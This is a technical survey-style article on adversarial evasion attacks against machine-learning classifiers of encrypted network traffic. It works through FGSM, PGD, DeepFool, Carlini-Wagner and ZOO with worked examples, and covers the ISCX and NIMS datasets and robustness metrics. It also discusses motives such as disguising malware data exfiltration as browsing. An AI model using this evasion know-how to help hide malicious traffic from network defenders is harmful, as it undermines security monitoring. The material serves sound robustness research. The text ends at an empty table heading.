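# Adversarial robustness of deep and classical classifiers for encrypted network traffic

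## Encrypted traffic classifiers and what it means to attack them

An encrypted traffic classifier infers what a network connection carries, such as a video stream, a chat session or a file transfer, without decrypting it. Network operators use these classifiers to give voice calls priority over downloads, enforce policies and look for threats. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these classifiers, also lists lawful interception as a use. The classifiers use what encryption leaves exposed, mainly the sizes, directions and timing of packets, the small units in which computers send data.

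A sender can change a traffic classifier's input by padding or delaying packets, which may change the classifier's output. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a classifier still classifies traffic correctly when someone deliberately alters its input. Researchers have built traffic classifiers from classical methods, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour search, and from deep neural networks, and they disagree about which group is more robust. Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy (2021), in *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, compared two classical classifiers with three deep ones. The deep classifiers were more robust in most of their tests, but not against every attack or on every division of the data.

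### What an observer can still see

The earliest classifiers used port numbers, the packet header fields that by convention indicate a service (22 for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines, and 80 for web pages). Later ones searched the content of packets for known patterns (deep packet inspection). Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood (2011), in *Can Encrypted Traffic be identified without Port Numbers*, showed that port numbers are unreliable. They changed the port in recorded SSH traffic and passed it to Wireshark, a common network analyser. With port 2200, Wireshark recognised none of the SSH packets, and with port 80 it labelled them as web traffic.

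Encryption then hid most of the data that deep packet inspection needs. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the application's data, and *SEROA* (2026) describes the resulting shift to packet length, packet direction, timing and a connection's early behavior. The outer headers stay readable because routers need the addresses to deliver packets. Part of the handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys, is also readable, and in ordinary TLS that part includes the server's name. SSH connections also have a readable opening. Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood attribute an earlier classifier's 86% detection rate for SSH to its use of the first 64 bytes of content, some of which are sent before encryption starts.

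A virtual private network (VPN) hides more by encrypting each packet whole, headers included, and putting it inside a new packet addressed to the VPN server. An observer between the user and that server sees one long exchange with a single machine and cannot read which sites or ports lie behind it. But the observer can still see pauses in the traffic, and large packets still produce large encrypted packets. The Budapest University of Technology and Economics' *VPN-nonVPN-Dataset* (2026) contains captures from both sides of a VPN tunnel that uses WireGuard, a recent protocol. For each of its 226,454 flows, it pairs the application label from inside the tunnel with statistics of the encrypted packets outside.

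*When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) points out that network conditions can shift the distributions of lengths, directions and timings, so a classifier has to tolerate some variation even without an attacker.

### Flow statistics, packet series and raw bytes

Most classifiers label flows. A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange on the same ports and transport protocol within a timeout. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) formally defines a one-way flow as a sequence of packets with the same source, destination, ports and protocol, in which no gap between successive packets exceeds the timeout. It defines a two-way flow as the union of two such sequences in opposite directions.

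The oldest way to represent a flow for a classifier is as a short list of summary statistics. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) lists the usual ones as packet and byte counts, duration, the distribution of packet lengths, the ratio of the two directions, and statistics of bursts and of the times between successive packets (inter-arrival times). Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, treat this approach as still effective under encryption, and results from Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood support this. Their decision tree, trained on campus traffic, detected 54% of the SSH packets in other traffic from the same campus when given only the header fields of individual packets. With flow statistics, it detected 96% of the SSH flows there and between 83% and 97% on three other networks, although for two of these the researchers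 had to use port numbers as the true labels.

*Early Online Classification of Encrypted Traffic* observes that a flow statistic such as total duration is available only after the flow has ended. By then it may be too late to prioritise or block the flow.

A packet time series keeps the packets in order. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues take the first packets of a flow and list either their sizes or the time gaps between them, multiplying each value by +1 if the packet goes from client to server and −1 if it goes the other way. A client request of 200 bytes followed by two server replies of 1,400 bytes each would become 200, −1400, −1400. *PRIME* (2025) uses four values for each packet: payload size, TCP window (the amount of data a receiver is ready to accept), inter-arrival time and direction. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) uses seven.

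Raw-byte classifiers take packet bytes as input instead of measurements. Because flows differ in length and most neural networks need fixed-size inputs, *PRIME* cuts long payloads and pads short ones with zeros, while *Traffic-CBM* takes 63 values from each of the first five packets. Good encryption makes bytes indistinguishable from random ones, so any useful information must come from headers, the readable part of the handshake, or the point where the data ends and the padding begins. However, *FlowCLIP* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the traffic in the most used dataset is not encrypted, so classifiers tested on it can also find patterns in readable payloads.

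### How the classifiers reach an answer

A C4.5 decision tree is a branching series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. A flow whose mean gap is below 0.2 seconds might go left and any other flow right, and so on down to a leaf that carries a class label. In training, the algorithm chooses each test by how well it separates the classes. Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood measure the mixture at a node by its entropy,

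I = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the node's training flows that belong to class i. A node with equal numbers of chat and voice flows has an entropy of 1 bit. If some threshold splits it into two equal branches, one 90% chat and the other 90% voice, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the algorithm prefers that threshold to any that brings a smaller fall. The finished tree gives the same answer however a feature moves, until the feature crosses a threshold, and then the answer can flip at once.

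The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN) stores the training flows and assigns each new flow the majority class among the k stored flows closest to it. Features with large numeric ranges would otherwise dominate the distance, so Maarouf and colleagues first rescaled every feature to a common range.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. A kernel function, which measures similarity between pairs of flows, lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. For more than two classes, practitioners combine several SVMs.

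A random forest classifies each flow by a vote among many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the flows and considers a random subset of features at each split, so the trees make different mistakes and the vote corrects some of them. Boosting also combines many trees, but trains them in sequence. In AdaBoost, the version that Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood tested, each round gives more weight to the flows that earlier trees misclassified.

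In a multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network that several traffic papers call an ANN, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training uses the derivative of a loss function with respect to the weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the right answer. An attacker who has the network can instead take the derivative with respect to the input.

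A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along its input, so one filter can respond to, say, three large packets in a row wherever they occur in the flow. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads the input one step at a time and updates an internal state, which is a list of numbers, at each step. The label depends on the final state. In a transformer, each element of the input, such as a byte or packet, receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and the network computes the weights from the elements themselves. Two packets far apart in a flow can therefore affect each other directly. Developers often pre-train transformers on unlabelled traffic. For example, YaTC, which *SEROA* reviews, learns to reconstruct traffic bytes that were masked during training.

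A full description of a classifier includes its input as well as its architecture. According to *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, effectiveness depends on the combination of the two. Their effects are hard to separate in practice because researchers usually give classical methods flow statistics and deep ones packet series or bytes. If a random forest on statistics withstands attacks better than a transformer on bytes, either the architecture or the input may be the reason. Maarouf and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all five classifiers the same five flow statistics. But their CNN and RNN then received five summary numbers in an arbitrary order, so the CNN's filters and the RNN's internal state had no real packet sequence to learn from.

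### The ISCX and NIMS datasets

Maarouf and colleagues ran their comparison on two public collections, and the larger, ISCX VPN-nonVPN, recurs throughout the literature. Draper-Gil, Lashkari and colleagues (2016), in *Characterization of Encrypted and VPN Traffic using Time-related Features*, recorded it at the University of New Brunswick. Members of their laboratory used accounts for two invented people, Alice and Bob, and generated 28 GB of traffic of seven types:

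- browsing with Firefox and Chrome
- email
- chat, for instance over ICQ, Skype and Facebook
- streaming from YouTube and Vimeo
- file transfer
- voice calls over Facebook, Skype and Hangouts
- peer-to-peer file sharing with BitTorrent programs

The researchers recorded each type of traffic both over an ordinary connection and through a commercial VPN, which gives 14 classes. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *VPN-nonVPN dataset (ISCXVPN2016)* page, they closed every application except the one they were recording to keep the labels clean. Some overlap remained, because a Hangouts call in a browser also produced flows that were labeled as browsing.

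All 23 features are based on time. They are the flow's duration, bytes per second, packets per second, and the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of five quantities: the forward inter-arrival time ("fiat" in the files), the backward inter-arrival time ("biat"), the time between packets in either direction, and the lengths of the flow's active and idle periods. Draper-Gil and colleagues chose time-based features partly for speed and partly so that the method would not depend on the type of encryption.

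The classes are not easy to separate even without an attacker. When Draper-Gil and colleagues first split VPN from ordinary traffic and then sorted each part by type, C4.5 reached an average precision of 0.84 on the VPN part and 0.89 on the rest (precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right). When they sorted traffic into all 14 classes in one step, average precision was about 0.78 with C4.5 and 0.71 with KNN.

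NIMS, from Dalhousie University, is narrower. Alshammari and Zincir-Heywood connected a client on their own test network to four SSH servers across the internet and ran shell login, remote graphical windows (X11), local tunnelling, remote tunnelling, and the file-copying services SCP and SFTP. All six services look like SSH from outside, so the task is to tell which one is running inside the encrypted connection. The labels are reliable because the researchers knew which service they were running. The recordings also contain almost 700,000 flows of other traffic, which Maarouf and colleagues left out.

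| | ISCX VPN-nonVPN | NIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 14: seven traffic types, with and without VPN | 6 SSH services |
| Features per flow | 23, on timing and rates | 22, on timing, packet lengths, packet and byte counts, and protocol |
| Timeout for a flow | 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Records that Maarouf and colleagues used | 18,757 | 14,344 |

Both collections were produced in laboratories and are small by current standards. CESNET-QUIC22, which the *FlowCLIP* experiments use, by comparison holds about 153 million flows from an internet provider's backbone. Later audits also found faults in ISCX that matter for any result based on it.

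### Evasion attacks and the people who might use them

*The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis et al., 2019) distinguishes attacks that tamper with a classifier's training data from attacks that alter its inputs during prediction. In an evasion attack, which is the second kind, the attacker changes an input so that the trained classifier misclassifies it.

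Sadeghzadeh and colleagues define a successful attack formally. Let x be the original input, y its true class, f the classifier and x′ the altered input. The attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y while the true class of x′ is still y. Without the last condition, an attack could count as successful even if it turned a voice call into traffic that was no longer a voice call.

Researchers usually limit the size of the change d = x′ − x so that the true class stays the same. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and the size is measured with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, max |dᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σ dᵢ²). Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Shifting five features by 0.1 each has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.22, whereas shifting one feature by 0.2 has a size of 0.2 in both. A claim that a classifier withstands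 ε = 0.1 is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified.

The units of the perturbation budget should also be stated. Most experiments apply the budget after rescaling the features, so 0.1 may mean a tenth of a feature's standard deviation. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, that is a change of four seconds. Even a change with a small norm may be impossible in real traffic. For example, an attack may raise the mean gap between packets above the maximum gap, which no sequence of packets can do. Feature-space attacks alter the feature values without checking for this, while realizable attacks produce traffic that a sender can transmit and that still serves its original purpose.

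Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's internals, including its weights or thresholds. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may include scores for each class or only the label. Maarouf and colleagues assumed white-box access. This is a severe test and a sensible way to find weak points, but few people outside a network operator would have such access to its classifier. An outsider might train a substitute model and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target (a transfer attack).

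The motives for attacking a traffic classifier are ordinary. Many people use VPNs for privacy or, as Draper-Gil and colleagues mention, to get around censorship, and may not want an observer to infer what they are doing from packet timings. Customers whose provider slows down video have a reason to disguise it as other traffic. Attackers who use malware to send stolen data out of a company have a reason to make that traffic look like browsing. *VPN Traffic Analysis*, a survey of work from 2016 to 2025, warns that the blind spots VPNs create for operators can conceal malicious activity.

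The attacker's motive determines what counts as success. Any wrong label may be enough for the privacy seeker. The throttled customer needs a label that the provider treats better, and the malware author needs one that raises no alarm, so both must steer the classifier towards particular classes, which is harder. Attackers also differ in how well they can tolerate side effects such as delay. A voice call becomes unusable if its packets wait half a second, while stolen files can leak out slowly over a night. Most experiments count any wrong label as a success and do not penalise delay, so they most closely represent the privacy seeker, and specifically one who can tolerate any delay.

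### Measures of robustness

Traffic papers often report the F1 score. For a given class, let TP be the flows correctly assigned to it, FP the flows wrongly assigned to it, and FN the flows of that class that went elsewhere. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier can have high accuracy while failing on a rare class, and the F1 score helps detect this. If a classifier labels every flow as browsing in a set of 90 browsing flows and 10 chat flows, its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for browsing and zero for chat, or 0.47 on average. Maarouf and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the classes and computed F1 from those averages, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether an attack ruined performance on one class or reduced it slightly on all of them.

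Other measures depend directly on the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the classifier's worst-case accuracy within that budget, since a better attack might find errors that the first one missed. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, though some papers divide by all inputs, which gives a lower figure. Mean minimal perturbation has no fixed budget and is the average size of the smallest change to each input that alters the classifier's output. In practice, the change an attack finds may not be the smallest, so the average can overstate the safety margin.

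These measures can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose an attack with budget ε = 0.1 reduces model A's accuracy from 90% to 50% and model B's from 70% to 45%. A loses 40 percentage points and B loses 25. If the attack does not alter inputs that were already misclassified, its success rate is 44% on A (40 of 90) and 36% on B (25 of 70). B is more robust by both measures, but A has the higher robust accuracy, with 50% of traffic still classified correctly under attack compared with 45% for B.

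Suppose that in both models the inputs that fail within a budget of 0.1 do so at a change of 0.05, and that the remaining inputs fail at 0.12 for A and 1.0 for B. The mean minimal perturbation over the initially correct inputs is then 0.09 for A and 0.66 for B. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.15 reduces A's accuracy to zero, while B's stays at 45%. Because a single budget can favor a model that fails completely at a slightly larger one, careful studies plot accuracy against a range of budgets. Robust accuracy at the matching budget is most useful to an operator choosing a classifier for a known threat. On its own, it is a misleading measure of whether neural networks as such resist alteration better than trees, because it also rewards a model for being more accurate before the attack.

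## How the gradient, minimal-perturbation and zeroth-order attacks work

Maarouf and colleagues attacked their five classifiers with PGD, DeepFool and ZOO, which work on different principles and have different stopping conditions. PGD repeats a simpler attack, FGSM, in small steps, and ZOO takes its objective from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Researchers developed all five attacks on image classifiers, so most measurements of the attacks themselves concern images. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (2019) is one of the works that brought adversarial perturbations to networking, demonstrating them on intrusion detection and traffic classification.

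An invented classifier with two features is enough to follow each attack by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the mean forward and mean backward inter-arrival times of a flow, standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The classifier computes the score

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

and answers "chat" if the score is positive and "streaming" if it is negative. A chat flow with x = (0.3, 0.5) has a score of 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the answer is right. The boundary between the two answers is the straight line f(x) = 0. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) everywhere, which means that an attacker can lower the score by reducing x₁, by raising x₂, or by doing both.

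### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the behaviour of linear models. If w is the vector of a linear model's weights, adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. Suppose that no element of η may be larger than ε. The greatest increase then comes from moving every feature by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, η = ε sign(w), and the greatest decrease comes from the opposite move. Either way the score changes by

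ε‖w‖₁ = ε Σ|wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of features and m the average size of a weight. The limit on each feature stays the same as n grows, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. In the example m is 1.5, so ε = 0.1 can shift the score by 0.3. With 23 features of the same average weight, it could shift the score by 3.45.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common ones are close enough to linear for the same step to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss J that the network was trained to reduce:

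x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the true label. The attacker needs a single pass of back-propagation, which also computes gradients during training.

For the chat flow, a standard loss is J = log(1 + e^(−f(x))), which grows as the score falls. Its gradient at x = (0.3, 0.5) is (−0.71, 0.35), and the signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the flow to (0.2, 0.6), where the score is 0.3 and the answer is still "chat". With ε = 0.25, it moves the flow to (0.05, 0.75), where the score is −0.15 and the answer is "streaming". The answer changes once ε exceeds 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, the original score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

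On a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, so if it fails at ε = 0.1, no other change within that budget can succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attack at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

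The direction of the change matters as well as its size. If an attacker picked the two signs at random with ε = 0.25, only one of the four combinations (x₁ down and x₂ up) would change the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean random noise does not change a linear score on average, so a classifier that tolerates noise may still fail under attack.

Taking the sign also fixes the length of the step. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, gives the formula without the sign function. Read literally, that formula moves the example flow by 0.25 × (−0.71, 0.35). This only lowers the score to 0.16, so the attack fails at the same ε that succeeds with the sign function.

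FGSM becomes unreliable when the boundary curves. To see this, add a term to the example:

g(x) = f(x) + 2(x₁ − 0.3)².

At the chat flow, g has the same score and gradient as f, so FGSM takes the same step, but the score after the step is now 0.6 − 3ε + 2ε². At ε = 0.25 the score is −0.025, so the attack succeeds. At ε = 1.5 it is 0.6 again, because the step has passed all the way through the streaming region. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets FGSM could not fool a network on every image even with a very large ε, and such overshooting may explain why.

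FGSM also has a targeted form for an attacker, such as the throttled customer, who wants a particular wrong answer. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker computes the loss for the desired label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it: x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)). The two forms give the same result when there are only two classes, but with the 14 classes of ISCX, the targeted form may point in quite a different direction.

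### PGD: repeated steps inside a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change δ in S that gives the highest loss L. The outer minimisation is robust training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

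FGSM attempts the inner problem in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at every point it reaches:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, it limits each feature's change to at most ε. Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point within the budget. In their hardest tests, they repeated the attack from several such points because different starts can lead to different solutions.

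With ε = 0.25, α = 0.1 and a start at the original flow, PGD moves the example to (0.2, 0.6), then to (0.1, 0.7), where the score is exactly zero, and then to (0, 0.8). Both features have now changed by 0.3, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.25 and returns the flow to (0.05, 0.75), which FGSM reached in one step. PGD has no advantage on a straight boundary. It does much better than FGSM on the curved score g with ε = 1.5, where FGSM failed. The gradient for x₁ shrinks to zero at x₁ = −0.2, so x₁ stops there while x₂ continues up to 2.0, and the score falls to −1.4.

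PGD's result still depends on the step size and the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1. With these settings and ε = 0.25, PGD moves the flow in the original example to (0.2, 0.6), where its score is 0.3. The flow then counts as robust, although FGSM fools the classifier within the same budget.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much such settings matter on a network they had trained to resist PGD. The network recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and every test used an L∞ budget of 0.3.

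| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Every row tests the same network, and only the attacker's effort changes. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where a resistant network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A comparison of two traffic classifiers can therefore mislead if the attack on one used fewer or less suitable steps.

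Adding steps and restarts to PGD eventually stops improving the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for five images from each dataset and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss, and their evidence comes from image networks, so a researcher attacking a traffic classifier still has to check that more steps and restarts don't change the result.

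PGD can also use an L2 budget, in which case it typically steps along the gradient itself and projects onto a ball instead of a box. In the example, an L2 budget of 0.25 can lower the score by at most 0.25 × √5 = 0.56, which leaves a score of 0.04 and the answer "chat". An L∞ budget of 0.25 is enough to change the answer.

### DeepFool: the shortest way to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked how far an input is from a different answer. They define the robustness of a classifier at x as

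Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that the label of x + r differs from the label of x.

No budget appears in this definition. The distance is what the attack is meant to find.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest route to the boundary is a perpendicular line, and its length and direction follow directly from the score and the weights:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

In the example, r = −(0.6 / 5) × (2, −1) = (−0.24, 0.12). The flow moves to (0.06, 0.62), where the score is exactly zero. The step's length is 0.6 / √5 = 0.27. Because a point on the boundary does not yet have a new label, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. This brings the score to −0.012 and changes the label to "streaming".

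DeepFool's largest change to a single feature is 0.24, more than the 0.2 that FGSM needs. However, FGSM's change of (−0.2, 0.2) has an L2 length of 0.28, slightly more than DeepFool's. Each attack therefore makes the smaller change in its own norm, which is L∞ for FGSM and L2 for DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive an L∞ version of DeepFool, which in this example takes the same step as FGSM at its threshold, (−0.2, 0.2).

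When the boundary curves, DeepFool replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On the curved score g, the first step, (−0.24, 0.12), leaves a score of 0.115. The gradient there is (1.04, −1), so the next step is (−0.058, 0.055). After one more small step, the flow is practically on the boundary, 0.350 from where it started. The closest point on the boundary is only 0.336 from the start, in a slightly different direction that the linear approximation at the starting point does not show. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but they believe its perturbations come close.

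With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k by dividing the gap between the current class's score and class k's score by the length of that gap's gradient. It then moves toward the nearest boundary, which may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, a class with a gap of 0.3 and a gradient of length 0.5 lies at a distance of 0.6, while a class with a larger gap of 0.6 and a gradient of length 2.24 lies at a distance of only 0.27. Because the attack targets whichever wrong class is closest, it suits the privacy seeker but not the throttled customer.

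Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM, using the smallest ε for FGSM that made 90% of the images misclassified. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, FGSM's perturbations were about five times as large. The choice of attack also changed the ranking of two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DeepFool's average perturbation, relative to the size of the image, was 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet appeared more robust. FGSM reversed the order, with averages of 0.035 and 0.047. DeepFool's ranking deserves more weight because its perturbations were much smaller and still changed the labels.

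Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each perturbation's length by ‖x‖₂, the length of the input vector, and average the ratio over the inputs. This works less well for flow statistics than for images. After standardisation, a flow with average values for every feature has a length of zero, so the ratio is undefined, and for flows close to the average it is very large. For standardised features like those of Maarouf and colleagues, the perturbation's absolute length is safer to report.

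Minimal steps also serve as a building block for universal perturbations, single changes computed in advance that fool a classifier on most inputs.

### Carlini-Wagner: distance plus a penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also looked for the smallest change, but for a chosen wrong class t. The requirement that the classifier answer t is awkward for gradient methods, because a label jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually. Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement with a penalty P and minimised

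‖δ‖₂² + c · P(x + δ),

where

P(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The values Zᵢ are the logits, the scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the logit of class t. Once class t's logit is at least as large as every other, the penalty is zero and only shortening δ can reduce the objective further. A positive κ requires class t's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which lengthens the perturbation but makes it more likely to work against other models as well.

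In the example, the penalty for the target "streaming" is max(f(x′), 0), and the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(0.6 + 2δ₁ − δ₂, 0).

If c = 0.1, the best δ is (−0.1, 0.05). The score is still 0.35, because a larger step would add more to the distance term than it would take off the penalty. When c is 0.24 or more, the best δ is (−0.24, 0.12), the same step DeepFool takes. If the attacker sets κ = 0.5, the score has to fall to −0.5, and the size of the perturbation grows from 0.27 to 0.49.

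The right value of c differs from input to input, so Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works for each one. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger because gradient descent reduced the penalty first and did little to reduce the distance. A full search takes a lot of computation. To compare different penalties, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

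The form of the penalty also affects the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties, and the best produced perturbations about a third as long as the worst, which was based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier attacks had favoured. When a network is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input. For one of the rejected penalties, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large near the end. A penalty based on logits avoids this problem because logits change almost linearly between the original and the altered image.

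The same weakness had made defensive distillation look far more effective than it was. In this defence, a developer trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, smoothing both networks' outputs during training. Earlier attacks had succeeded on 95% of inputs without the defence and 0.5% with it, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% either way. Small changes to the inputs could still cause misclassification, but the earlier attacks had missed them because they had no useful gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make any kind of classifier look robust.

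Image attacks must also keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing every altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and optimising w instead of the pixel. They also rounded the results to whole brightness levels, because their perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them. Flow features have similar limits, since a duration cannot be negative and a packet count must be a whole number. But traffic features also constrain one another, which separate limits on each feature cannot express. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues criticise an earlier study, which used the Carlini-Wagner attack against a neural network trained on packet sizes and inter-arrival times, for leaving out how much traffic overhead the changes would add.

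### ZOO: estimating the gradient from the outputs

All the attacks described so far need the classifier's gradient. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attack keeps the Carlini-Wagner objective with two changes.

Since an outsider cannot see the logits, Chen and colleagues build the penalty from the logarithms of the output probabilities. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, it is

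P(x′) = max( log F_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of log Fᵢ(x′), −κ ),

where Fᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class i and y is the original label. If the example classifier converts its scores to probabilities in the standard way, it gives the chat flow a probability of 0.65 for "chat" and 0.35 for "streaming". The difference between their logarithms is 0.6, exactly the original score. The logarithm also helps when one class has nearly all the probability, because it keeps the penalty responsive to small changes.

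The other change concerns the gradient, which Chen and colleagues estimate one feature at a time by nudging that feature up and down:

∂P/∂xᵢ ≈ ( P(x + h eᵢ) − P(x − h eᵢ) ) / 2h.

The vector eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for all others, and h is small (0.0001 in all their experiments). In the example, raising x₁ by 0.0001 gives a score of 0.6002 and lowering it gives 0.5998. Dividing the difference, 0.0004, by 0.0002 gives 2. The same procedure for x₂ gives (0.5999 − 0.6001) / 0.0002 = −1. After four queries the attacker has the full gradient, (2, −1), without seeing the formula.

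A full gradient for n features costs 2n queries, so the price depends heavily on the classifier's input:

| Input | Values | Queries for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Flow statistics selected by Maarouf and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
| All ISCX flow statistics | 23 | 46 |
| Five packets with 63 values each | 315 | 630 |
| Colour image, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 24,576 |
| Colour image, 299 × 299 pixels | 268,203 | 536,406 |

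An attack may need hundreds of gradients, so Chen and colleagues update a single feature, or a small batch, before estimating again. Each estimate takes two queries per feature. They choose the size of each update with Adam, a standard optimisation method that adapts its steps to earlier gradients. For large images, they begin with coarse changes to whole areas and refine them later, concentrating on the areas where earlier changes were largest. Saving queries in these ways matters much less for a classifier with five or 23 inputs.

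With enough queries, ZOO almost matched the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks succeeded on all test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. ZOO's average perturbation on MNIST had an L2 length of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues limited ZOO to 1,500 rounds of 128 estimated derivatives, or about 384,000 queries per image. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on all of them with perturbations about a third as long.

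The remaining 11.1% of images were not robust, since the white-box attack fooled the same network on every image. Chen and colleagues retried one of these images, a picture of a bagel, with a much longer run and the harder goal of making the network classify it as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, so the bagel would have counted as robust if they had stopped after 15,000 rounds.

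The step size can cause the same problem on a small classifier. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for small images, at which an Adam update moves a feature by about 0.01 when the gradient is steady. Ten updates move x₁ in the example by at most 0.1, which lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4. A researcher who stopped there would report that ZOO had failed, although the boundary is 0.27 away and the gradient estimate was perfect. Larger steps would cross the boundary sooner but might overshoot and make the perturbation larger than necessary.

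ZOO also needs the classifier's scores. An attacker who sees only the final label learns nothing from most queries, because changing the input by 0.0001 hardly ever changes the label. Chen and colleagues point out that their method applies in principle to any classifier that returns scores, not only neural networks. In practice, the scores must also respond to small changes in the input, and a decision tree's scores usually do not.

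### How to read a score under each attack

PGD, DeepFool and ZOO each produce a set of altered flows. The classifier's accuracy or F1 score on these flows means something different for each attack, although the scores are easy to compare.

| Attack | What limits it | Figure to read | What a correct answer after the attack can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
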